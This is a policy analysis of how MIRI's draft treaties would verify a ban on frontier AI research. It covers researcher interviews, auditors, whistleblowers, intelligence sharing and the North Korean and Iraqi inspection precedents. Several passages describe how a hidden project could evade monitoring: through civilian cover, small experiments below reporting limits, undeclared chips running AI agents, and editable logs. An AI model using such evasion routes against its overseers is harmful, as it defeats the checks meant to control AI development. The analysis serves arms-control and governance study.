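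Under both drafts, a Research Controls division with a representative from every member state would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled. States would have to prevent banned research. They could permit controlled research if they monitored it and let the division review it. Neither draft specifies which fields belong in which class. Changing how a model is prompted would probably remain unrestricted under the first draft, because its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change the model's weights.

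The division could revise the boundaries of restricted research as the field changed. The first draft lets the agency's director-general change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This would let a single official make a scientist's work illegal overnight, though a slower procedure might leave a dangerous new method legal for months.

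Nobody has found a clear way to separate research that makes AI more capable from research that does not. Dean and Larsen, whose plan for AI companies depends on this distinction, count any work that raises capabilities as capabilities research, even if its main purpose is safety. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. They also list misclassified research among the loopholes that worry them most, because a company can misclassify its work without meaning to deceive anyone.

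The drafts forbid states from doing banned research or helping others do it, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. This is meant to stop a company in one country from hiring an engineer in a second who runs experiments on chips in a third, while each government denies responsibility. Every state would also need a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and give people who accidentally discover a forbidden result a secure way to report it.

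### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and reports of six leading models, then raised the figure to allow for companies that publish no such lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

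Wider definitions produce much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

An agency could realistically interview the smallest of these groups. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 100 interviews a week. Interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees would take 1,400 a week, which is possible for a large organisation but expensive, and a yearly conversation would reveal little about most of them. The agency could not interview millions, so it would have to assume that newcomers cannot make much progress without help from the experienced few.

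That assumption is reasonable for the largest training runs, which require rare practical experience, but weaker for new ideas. Scher and colleagues themselves say that an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A government could also recruit talented graduates before they had published a paper.

### Interviews and employment records

Both drafts allow interviews with people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. The agency would conduct these interviews under the first draft, and the United States and China would conduct them under the second. A cover story is harder to maintain when many people have to tell it consistently, so inspectors could question colleagues separately about the same project, compare their answers, and check them against travel, payroll and computing records.

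The November draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects researchers from harassment or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but few would reveal a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials. Such interviews would be better at exposing research that a company hides from its government than research that the government itself hides.

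Inspectors would also track where these people work. The first draft covers their "employment status and whereabouts", while the second drops "whereabouts". The most useful warning would be a pattern, such as twenty specialists in the same technique leaving their jobs within a few months for unidentifiable employers.

A sudden halt in publication can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. This kind of clue would be less useful under a research ban, because law-abiding scientists would stop publishing too. Employment records would then matter more, because people who had honestly changed fields would have a record of new work.

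### Auditors inside laboratories

The drafts would place permanent auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that closely resemble restricted research. An auditor who attends meetings and reads internal messages can learn what a team is trying to do, which can't be determined by metering its power use.

The closest thing to a trial took place at Anthropic in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff examined data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They reached clear conclusions without unrestricted access to the company's systems.

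Auditors verifying a ban could not publish much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the information METR had found most useful, to keep it from helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. A treaty could use a similar rule, but other states would have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

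The November draft makes this harder by drawing its auditors from the United States and China. A Chinese auditor in an American laboratory, or an American in a Chinese one, would see the knowledge that the treaty is supposed to keep from spreading. Anthropic also invited METR in and had no treaty violation to hide. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has since announced plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with about as much access as its own risk teams have. Their experience should show whether outsiders who stay for years notice more than visitors do.

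### A list of approved training methods

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors who check the code of reported training runs could compare it with a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research to develop it. This is one of the few ways to detect research from a physical record instead of from people's memories.

A developer could stay off the list by keeping experiments below the reporting level, and useful experiments can be far smaller. Patel and Han compared methods in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP each, and one H100 could complete a run of that size in about three hours.

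The dependence on scale that Davidson describes would help inspectors. If a method shows its value only in large runs, researchers need large runs to discover it, and those are much easier to detect. The list would therefore protect better against methods that matter at the frontier than against tricks that work at every size. It would also need to cover data, since a developer could combine approved code with a much better dataset.

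### Whistleblowers

People working on a secret project could expose it. Both drafts protect employees, officials, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as family members and close associates who are at risk. States could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and any contract that forbade them to speak would be void. They could report anonymously, and revealing a protected person's identity would violate the treaty. Member states would have to offer asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit. Scher and colleagues also suggest financial rewards.

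These promises are most credible when the violator is a company. If a government runs the project, the state that is supposed to protect informants has the most reason to punish them. Asylum avoids this problem for anyone who can get out, but a government can take away the passports of its most important researchers or stop their families from leaving. Separately, secret reports have to reach the agency safely and withstand its scrutiny.

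Even so, asylum for informants may be the most valuable of the drafts' provisions on research, because an informant can explain a project's purpose, name its staff and say where to look. The best historical evidence of informants' value comes from a treaty that had no inspectors.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped found it but secretly expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also made vaccines and other civilian products. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

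Western governments had suspicions but little proof. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account from inside only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, the network's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

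The Soviet biological weapons programme casts doubt on Scher and colleagues' view, on which the MIRI drafts depend, that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice any large effort involving many researchers and AI chips. The programme employed several times as many people as they estimate work at all the top AI companies combined, yet nobody outside had a clear picture of it for 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Its civilian work gave it good cover. An AI project could similarly hide behind medical or industrial research, which the drafts do not restrict.

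Comparing an AI ban to the Biological Weapons Convention is too pessimistic in some respects. The convention gave nobody the right to interview staff, audit laboratories or inspect sites. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, whereas many AI researchers have worked abroad and have friends at rival companies. A large AI project also needs thousands of scarce chips, while a biological laboratory can use equipment that any vaccine maker might buy.

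Interviews did yield information once they began. When British and American experts visited the Vector institute in Siberia in 1991, a staff member told the British scientist David Kelly that they had been working with smallpox. But the visits followed Pasechnik's defection. An AI agency could not wait 14 years for a similar defector, because progress at threefold a year would make its thresholds more than 200 times weaker in five years.

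### Paying scientists to do something else

A research ban would put some very skilled people out of work, giving them a strong motive to sell their skills. Western governments faced this problem when the Soviet Union collapsed. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research and kept them in contact with colleagues abroad. Scher and colleagues treat the center as a model for following researchers' careers and for using incentives alongside penalties.

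Some evidence suggests that the money helped. In 2005 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less willing. Considering an offer is very different from accepting it. Still, a fifth of 5,000 AI researchers would be 1,000 people, more than enough for a secret project.

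Supporting AI researchers would also cost far more than supporting unpaid Soviet physicists did. At $500,000 a year each, 5,000 researchers would cost $2.5 billion annually. That is much less than companies spend on data centres, but governments would have to keep paying for as long as the ban lasted, possibly for decades. Host countries can also lose interest, as Russia did when it left the centre in 2015.

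Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. It shows that a state can control experts by paying them well. But those engineers kept building rockets for their new employer, whereas a research ban requires experts to stop their research.

### When AI agents do the research

All these methods assume that people do the research, which was becoming less true by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

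The company also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

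METR's findings suggest that such help was already speeding up development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. An agency that monitored only public models would have underestimated it.

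Headcounts are less useful for verification when AI agents do some of the research. If AI quadruples each person's output, a project that once needed 150 experts would need about 40. A group of 40 is easier to house in one building, easier to vet for loyalty and less likely to include a defector like Vladimir Pasechnik. The agents also can't expose the project by changing jobs, attending conferences or seeking asylum, as human researchers might.

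For now, people with good judgement about what research to try next are still worth monitoring, and there are probably only hundreds of them. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers had. At 129 moments when the researchers had gone off course, its best model did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when they had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. But the human advantage is shrinking, since the best model of five months earlier had scored 51 per cent on the first test.

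Agents can leave complete records, which is an advantage for inspectors. A scientist can think of a new method without recording it, but an agent's thinking happens on a chip, where its operator can save every word. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the transcripts of most internal AI use and link each experiment to the agent that started it. An inspector could then trace a suspicious training run back to the instruction that led to it. This would work only on declared computers whose operators could not edit the logs.

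AI agents running on undeclared chips would make secret research cheaper. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $18,000 buys 6,000 hours, or about 16 days on 16 chips. A hidden team would still need a copy of a capable model. As agents improve, verifying a research ban would depend less on knowing who the researchers are and more on controlling model weights and monitoring inference. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could substantially automate its own development, partly to avoid this.

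### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Critics can object that a research ban would make it illegal to develop, teach or publish some ideas. American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also restricted the export of cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996.

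Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be narrow, at least outside AI, and that most researchers want to obey the law. They expect restrictions on funding and publication to discourage most dangerous work before anyone has to be punished. They also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The scientists bound by that agreement supported it, but many AI researchers do not share MIRI's view of the danger. A ban on AI research might therefore have to rely much more on penalties, which Scher and colleagues say may need to be severe.

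A strict ban could also stop some of the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for, because work on understanding or controlling AI often makes it more useful. The controlled class would allow such projects under supervision, provided that the Research Controls division has enough expert staff to review them quickly.

The objection to surveillance is more serious, because governments would keep lists of scientists, question them and follow their careers. A government that wanted to intimidate its critics could easily misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal authority, international control and transparency as safeguards, and say that verification should use non-invasive methods.

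The comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is possible and near. A more widely acceptable reply is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to build a given AI system. If research continues freely, a government that still wants to enforce a compute limit will eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Monitoring several thousand specialists is less intrusive, although tens of thousands of people might come under suspicion if the definition of restricted research expanded.

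## How would the agency turn members' secret intelligence into evidence?

The agency would depend on members' intelligence services to find undeclared sites, but few states would let a rival's spies decide who has cheated. In both MIRI drafts, the agency's Information Consolidation division would therefore compare the services' secret material with what the agency already knew and give its own analysis to the Executive Council, the body of states that governs the agency.

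In *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), Acton explains that intelligence services and inspectors have complementary strengths. Services are flexible and good at finding early evidence of secret activity. Inspectors can visit the site and settle whether the suspicion is correct, because states regard their agency as legitimate. Acton considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control, but warns that sharing it may lose a service its source and an agency its reputation for independence.

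### Why the agency would have no spies of its own

Scher and colleagues would leave intelligence gathering to the member states for two reasons. They say no treaty has given an international body its own intelligence service of the quality that states would need. They also think such a service is unnecessary, because any state that feared superintelligence would already be watching its rivals.

The second reason gives states a motive to collect intelligence, but not to share it. A government that discovers a rival's hidden data centre might prefer to keep watching it, sabotage it, or use the knowledge in private bargaining. It might also fear losing its source if it shares what it knows. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this fear often stops states from exposing violations even when they want to.

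Carnegie and Carson studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, members shared more intelligence and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA's inspection powers also grew in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not explain the whole decline. Still, the finding supports the drafts' emphasis on confidentiality.

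Carnegie and Carson also found that sharing intelligence gave the states that supplied it subtle leverage. An agency without its own spies sees only the intelligence its members choose to share, so a state with excellent satellites could report its rivals' violations but not its allies'.

### What Article X requires of states

Article X covers intelligence in both drafts and has three main rules about national technical means. States must use these means in accordance with international law. They must not interfere with those of other members, for example by jamming a satellite, or deliberately conceal anything in a way that impedes verification. The wording comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and several later arms control treaties have similar rules.

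These rules are harder to apply to AI than to missiles. Missile silos are outdoors, but data centres are always inside buildings and normally encrypt their traffic, so they hide a great deal for ordinary reasons. The 1972 treaty said that states did not have to change their existing construction practices. The drafts have no such exception, so negotiators would have to decide whether an underground data centre or an encrypted link counts as concealment.

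The drafts also include cyber capabilities among national technical means. Read literally, this could mean that a state interferes with verification when it keeps foreign hackers out of its data centres, even though the same defences protect model weights from theft. The requirement to obey international law might exclude such hacking, but states disagree about when cyber espionage is lawful. The drafts do not list human spies. A member could pass on what its spy had learned, but the state being spied on could still arrest the spy.

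Neither draft contains a general duty to share intelligence. States may choose what to submit, and the text encourages but does not oblige them to help monitor countries outside the agreement. The only partial exception is the article on training, which requires a state that discovers a training run above the thresholds to report it to the agency and halt it. The duty to halt suggests that the drafters were thinking of domestic runs, but the November draft applies it to runs that a state discovers through its "own verification efforts or otherwise", which could include American intelligence about a run in China. A duty to report foreign runs would be nearly impossible to enforce, because only the intelligence service that discovered the run would know about the discovery.

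### Following one report through the division

Suppose a member's intelligence service intercepts messages suggesting that 2,000 H100s are running in a closed aluminium smelter in another member state. The site is not on the register. Both drafts provide secure and confidential channels for reporting this to the agency. The November draft also lets the agency set standards for members' verification work, so it could require every report to state what the service observed, when, and by what general method. Neither draft includes a form for such reports.

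The division would then have to protect the report. The drafts require it to take precautions with commercial, industrial and state secrets, but do not specify how. IAEA staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. Intelligence services also use compartments, which restrict each secret to the few people who need it. The division could likewise keep the name of the supplying service in a separate file, so that the analysts studying the smelter see only a code number. Scher and colleagues also advise the agency to avoid collecting sensitive information whenever it can.

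Intelligence alliances commonly grade reports with a two-part code, though neither draft mentions grading. The code combines a letter from A to F for the source's reliability with a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. A plausible but unconfirmed claim from a usually reliable source would be B3. The two ratings are separate because a good source can repeat a false rumour. An international agency would find the letter harder to assign than a national service does, since the member supplying a report might refuse to identify its source. The agency could instead record how often each member's reports had proved correct.

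The drafts say that the division would analyse what it receives, but they don't describe how. The IAEA is the best model. Its *Information collection and evaluation* describes three streams: what a state declares, what inspectors find, and other material from open sources and third parties. Intelligence from other states is a very small part of the total. The IAEA validates it, compares it with the other streams and raises any inconsistency with the state concerned. According to the Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, former IAEA head Yukiya Amano said that the IAEA does not take any information "at face value". In a video series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, one speaker says a "coherent picture" is the only key to judging information from member states. Analysts who already know a country's programme well can tell whether a new claim fits.

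For the smelter, analysts would start with the register, chip sales and electricity records. At 700 watts each, 2,000 H100s draw 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling. That much power would be suspicious at a closed plant but could easily go unnoticed at a working smelter, which may use hundreds of times as much. Analysts could also order commercial satellite images to look for new cooling equipment.

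The agency would also search open sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that collects news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, then an analyst confirms or discards it. Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would include patents and hardware shipments. The IAEA draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year, but an AI agency would have to work much faster.

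If the suspicion survived these checks, the agency could ask for an explanation. Under both drafts, a member notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. The Executive Council can also request information based on the division's analysis, which would avoid naming the member that supplied the tip.

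Even five days may be too long to wait for a reply. The 2,000 chips could reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days. If the state took all five days to reply and then had another day to admit inspectors, the operators could finish a forbidden run or move the chips before anyone arrived. Article X does not require the council to seek an explanation before it considers an inspection, so the council could skip this step when warning the state would be dangerous.

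The division would finish by giving its analysis to the Executive Council, which could request more information, propose a challenge inspection or drop the matter. If the council later found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force. The drafts require "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for protective actions, but they define neither term and set no standard of proof for finding a violation.

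The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) says safeguards can provide only "credible assurance" that states are meeting their obligations, because absolute assurance is impossible. An AI agency could be more precise by telling the council how likely a violation was, which evidence supported that estimate, and what would change it.

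### What two reports are worth

Combining reports is easy to get wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 per cent of buildings like the smelter hide a cluster. The first service would intercept incriminating messages for about 50 per cent of the sites that hide one and, through rumour or misunderstanding, for about 5 per cent of those that don't. Its report is therefore ten times as likely if the site hides a cluster, which means the report has a likelihood ratio of ten.

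A second member then reports that the smelter contains AI chips, without revealing how it knows. If it has its own source, which would report 80 per cent of guilty sites and 4 per cent of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by both ratios:

- Starting odds: 1 to 99
- Odds after both reports: 1 × 10 × 20 to 99, or 200 to 99
- Probability: 200 ÷ (200 + 99) ≈ 67 per cent

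Counting makes the same result easier to see. Among 10,000 such buildings, 100 hide a cluster. The first service would report 50 of these and 495 of the others. The second would then report 40 of the 50 and about 20 of the 495. Of the roughly 60 buildings with two reports, 40 hide a cluster.

This calculation works only if the reports are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. If the second member had heard about the intercept only from the first, its report would leave the probability at about 9 per cent. The table also shows cases in which the agency is unsure whether the second report is a copy, calculated on the assumption that a member who copies would always repeat the first report.

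| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 1% |
| First report only | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent reports | 200 | 67% |
| Two reports, 10% chance that the second is a copy | 60 | 38% |
| Two reports, 50% chance that the second is a copy | 17 | 15% |
| Two reports, the second certainly a copy | 10 | 9% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of copying matters a great deal, because the second service would make its own mistake at an innocent site only 4 per cent of the time. If it reported such a site, copying would be the more likely explanation.

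Different reports would often repeat the same intelligence, because allied services constantly exchange it. Three governments could each send the agency the same intercept in different words. To combine the reports correctly, the division would need to know their original sources, which the suppliers want to hide. One solution would be to let a single trusted officer see the sources and tell the analysts only whether two reports share one.

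A member supplying intelligence could also lie. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the first member would accuse the smelter regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio of its report would fall from 10 to 3.8. The result also depends on the starting estimate, for which nobody has good data. Two independent reports would give a 17 per cent probability that the smelter hid a cluster if one building in a thousand did, and 96 per cent if one in ten did. The division should therefore settle on a starting estimate before any accusation arrives, when members have less reason to argue for a number that suits them.

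At a 67 per cent probability of guilt, one accusation in three would be false. That is enough to justify an inspection, which does limited harm to an innocent state, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions and a far worse one for military action.

### Who would see the information?

The two drafts have similar confidentiality rules, but the November draft adds an exception. The Coalition Technical Body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and it "does not filter or withhold" anything from them.

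| Information | First draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation, then informs all members | The agency shares it with the US and China |
| Intelligence from members | The agency must protect it | The agency must protect it, but also give it to the US and China |
| Identities of informants | The agency reveals them only when strictly necessary | Same rule, in conflict with the duty to withhold nothing |
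| Findings of challenge inspections | Inspectors pass on only what is pertinent | Same rule, but the US and China receive all inspection results |
| Models submitted for testing | Other states get no access without the owner's consent | Same rule, in conflict with the duty to withhold nothing |

Suppose the smelter is in China and the intercept is American. If the United States gave the report to the agency, the agency would have to give it to China. Chinese officials could then work out which communications were being intercepted and secure them. If the Chinese government was running the project, it could also move the chips. An American intelligence service would therefore keep the report to itself, and China would have the same reason to withhold what it knew about American sites. Britain or Japan would face this problem whenever it had intelligence about either power.

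The two powers would probably still share some intelligence. Each knows that the other has satellites, and commercial images can replace many secret ones. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence. The two powers might also share secrets about a third country if neither wanted it to break the rules.

But the least sensitive sources are also the least useful for finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and electricity monitoring as not useful. To find smaller clusters, they rely more on supply-chain records, informants and surveillance of the black market. Informants and agents inside smuggling networks are the sources an intelligence service would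 least want to expose to a rival.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Neither the United States nor China would rely for its security on an agency that might hide evidence of the other's cheating, and both will want to analyse the raw data themselves. Equal access to declarations, meter readings and inspection results would build trust. Negotiators went too far only in applying the rule to material that other states supply in confidence.

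The treaty would have to say plainly what the agency may withhold, because an intelligence service would not risk an agent's life on a lawyer's narrow reading of the rule. A sympathetic lawyer could support that reading with the rest of the draft, since the name of a source is arguably not information about compliance, and courts often let a specific rule, such as the one protecting informants, prevail over a general one.

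The rules on AI models conflict just as seriously. States must give the agency copies of models from monitored training runs on request. Under another article, states may access models they did not train only with the owner's permission. Yet the agency's duty to pass on everything would seem to require it to send those models to Washington and Beijing. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends its argument about disclosure to commercially sensitive information, and AI companies would have similar reasons to distrust an agency that could not keep their secrets.

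*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* forbids the International Superintelligence Agency to share information about a declared training run unless it determines that the run violates the treaty. If it finds a violation, it must give all members enough information to judge for themselves. This protects companies that obey the rules, but members have to trust the agency whenever it reports that a run was legal. But if a violation involved a powerful new training method, proving it to every member could spread the method that the treaty bans.

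The first draft's rule also covers only declared runs. Only the general duty to take precautions applies to members' intelligence. The Executive Council would have 15 members, and the draft does not specify how much of the underlying evidence they could see before voting.

### Ways to protect sources

The most direct remedy is originator control, the rule that nobody may pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the service that supplied it. Scher and colleagues mention it in their commentary as a practice the agency might adapt, but neither draft includes it in the treaty text. The United States could then let the division's analysts see the intercept but forbid them to show it to China. To allow this, the November draft would need an explicit exception to its duty to withhold nothing.

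Originator control also gives the supplier a veto over how the agency uses its intelligence. The United States could let the agency use evidence against one country but block similar evidence against an ally. In intelligence alliances, the rule can keep material from oversight bodies, which would make mistakes and abuse harder to discover.

Accused states object that they can't answer evidence they aren't allowed to see. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a statement calling on IAEA staff to disclose the origin of any outside information they use and defend its credibility before the IAEA's board. In an interview with Gevorgyan, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf argues that reliance on intelligence from certain states gradually politicised the IAEA's evaluations. These objections are serious, but members would share much less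 intelligence if the agency had to disclose all of it.

The agency could meet part of the objection by publishing its rules for grading and combining reports before it used them against anyone. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, criticised IAEA specialists for changing the inspection system over a decade without explaining the changes to member states. Members raised questions about the new approach in 2013, and the IAEA held six technical meetings with them before issuing a longer explanation.

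A second remedy is for the supplier or the division to circulate a sanitised summary, which omits details that would reveal the source. They might write that two independent sources indicate between 1,000 and 3,000 AI chips at the smelter, without quoting the intercepted messages. Council members would know what they were voting on but would have to trust someone else's judgement of the sources. A summary can still give a source away. If only four people knew about the chips, even naming the building would put all four under suspicion.

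The safest method is to treat secret intelligence only as a tip. The division would use the intercept to decide where to look, then gather evidence it could show to everyone, such as commercial satellite images, electricity records and the results of a visit. The accused state could challenge this evidence without learning about the intercept. The IAEA seems to have done something similar with Iran. According to the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, two IAEA reports in 2020 did not directly mention an archive Israel had obtained from Tehran, but referred to information that had passed an "extensive and rigorous corroboration process".

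Tips work best when a site leaves some trace that outsiders can find. A few dozen chips in an office basement might leave none, so the council would have to either order an inspection on secret evidence or not order one. The choice of site can also expose the source, because officials would wonder why inspectors had picked one closed smelter out of thousands of industrial buildings. The agency could disguise its reason by visiting several similar plants at once, but it would then inspect more innocent sites.

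## What happened when earlier inspectors relied on national intelligence?

Until 1991, the IAEA normally inspected only the nuclear sites that a state had declared. Iraq took advantage of this to work secretly on a bomb, partly in buildings at a nuclear centre that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Governments have since given inspectors secret intelligence about North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Iran. Some of it exposed real weapons programmes, and some was forged.

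### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until 1992. It then declared a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb, and said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, puts the amount at less than 100 grams.

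Inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and of the waste left over from extracting it. The two should have matched, because they supposedly came from the same fuel, but they did not. In an IAEA (1993) briefing, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The technicians must have extracted plutonium several times, so North Korea had more than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms. IAEA veterans recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that they had only just gained access to the most sensitive sampling methods, through their work in Iraq. The North Koreans let them take samples freely because they did not know how much inspectors could learn from them.

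The United States gave the IAEA satellite images showing possible locations for the missing waste. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the extraction plant and saw one storey with some military equipment in it. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At a second site, workers had covered what appeared to be a waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. The site's layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the inspectors already knew.

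Blix first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, he requested a special inspection in February 1993, the first time the IAEA had used this power for an undeclared site. IAEA staff showed the images to the agency's Board of Governors in a closed meeting, and the Board endorsed the request without a vote.

North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The inspectors had a good answer to the second objection, which was that their doubts came from samples of North Korea's own plutonium and they had used the images only to decide where to look next. Without those samples, the Board would have had to decide whether to believe an American accusation that North Korea denied.

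The IAEA's success did not lead to an inspection. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board found it in violation on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which only "invited" it to comply. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known plants but postponed access to the two suspect sites for at least five years. Fischer, writing while the deal was in force, thought this concession justified if the deal ended the weapons programme. The deal collapsed in 2002, before inspectors had reached either site, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

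### Iraq, 1991–98

After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles before it could freely sell oil again. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to enforce this, with the IAEA leading on nuclear weapons. UNSCOM could visit undeclared sites, and Iraq had no right to vet its inspectors.

The first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, expected a quick technical job. In an oral history interview, Ekeus (2000) describes how that changed in June 1991, when satellite intelligence led a joint team to a compound where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower, saw a convoy of trucks leaving by the back and chased it by car until armed Iraqis opened fire. The inspectors photographed the trucks' cargo, which was equipment for enriching uranium. The intelligence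 was useful only because a team could act on it before the trucks were gone.

UNSCOM soon had a routine for choosing sites to inspect. An American U-2 aircraft, formally under UNSCOM's command, photographed Iraq once or twice a week. Analysts looked for signs such as new ventilation on a factory roof or unusually heavy traffic, then sent helicopters for a closer look. They combined the photographs with inspectors' findings and tips from foreign intelligence services, including Israel's.

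Ekeus estimated that about 90 per cent of the suspicious places turned out to be innocent. That means about one in ten of UNSCOM's leads was right, close to the 9 per cent for a single unconfirmed report in the smelter example. UNSCOM could follow so many false leads because a helicopter could check them easily and because Iraq, having lost a war, had little power to refuse.

Inspectors were much slower to find the biological weapons programme. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admits in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the commission had no full-time biologist until 1994. It then learned from suppliers and Iraqi data that Iraq had bought tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, although hospitals normally need only kilograms. Iraqi officials said that clerks had kept increasing the order. In July 1995 they finally admitted having had an offensive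 programme but denied putting biological agents into weapons.

That denial lasted a month. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of several weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they led UNSCOM to a large collection of documents at a chicken farm he had owned. Kamel said in an interview that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. UNSCOM kept that statement secret, and American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was still hiding banned weapons.

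The defection also exposed a mistake by UNSCOM. In June, over Duelfer's objection, it had given the Security Council a fairly positive report on Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles in return for Iraq's promise to be honest about its biological programme. After August, Ekeus did not want Iraq to fool him again, and UNSCOM began intrusive inspections aimed at the security units that were hiding evidence.

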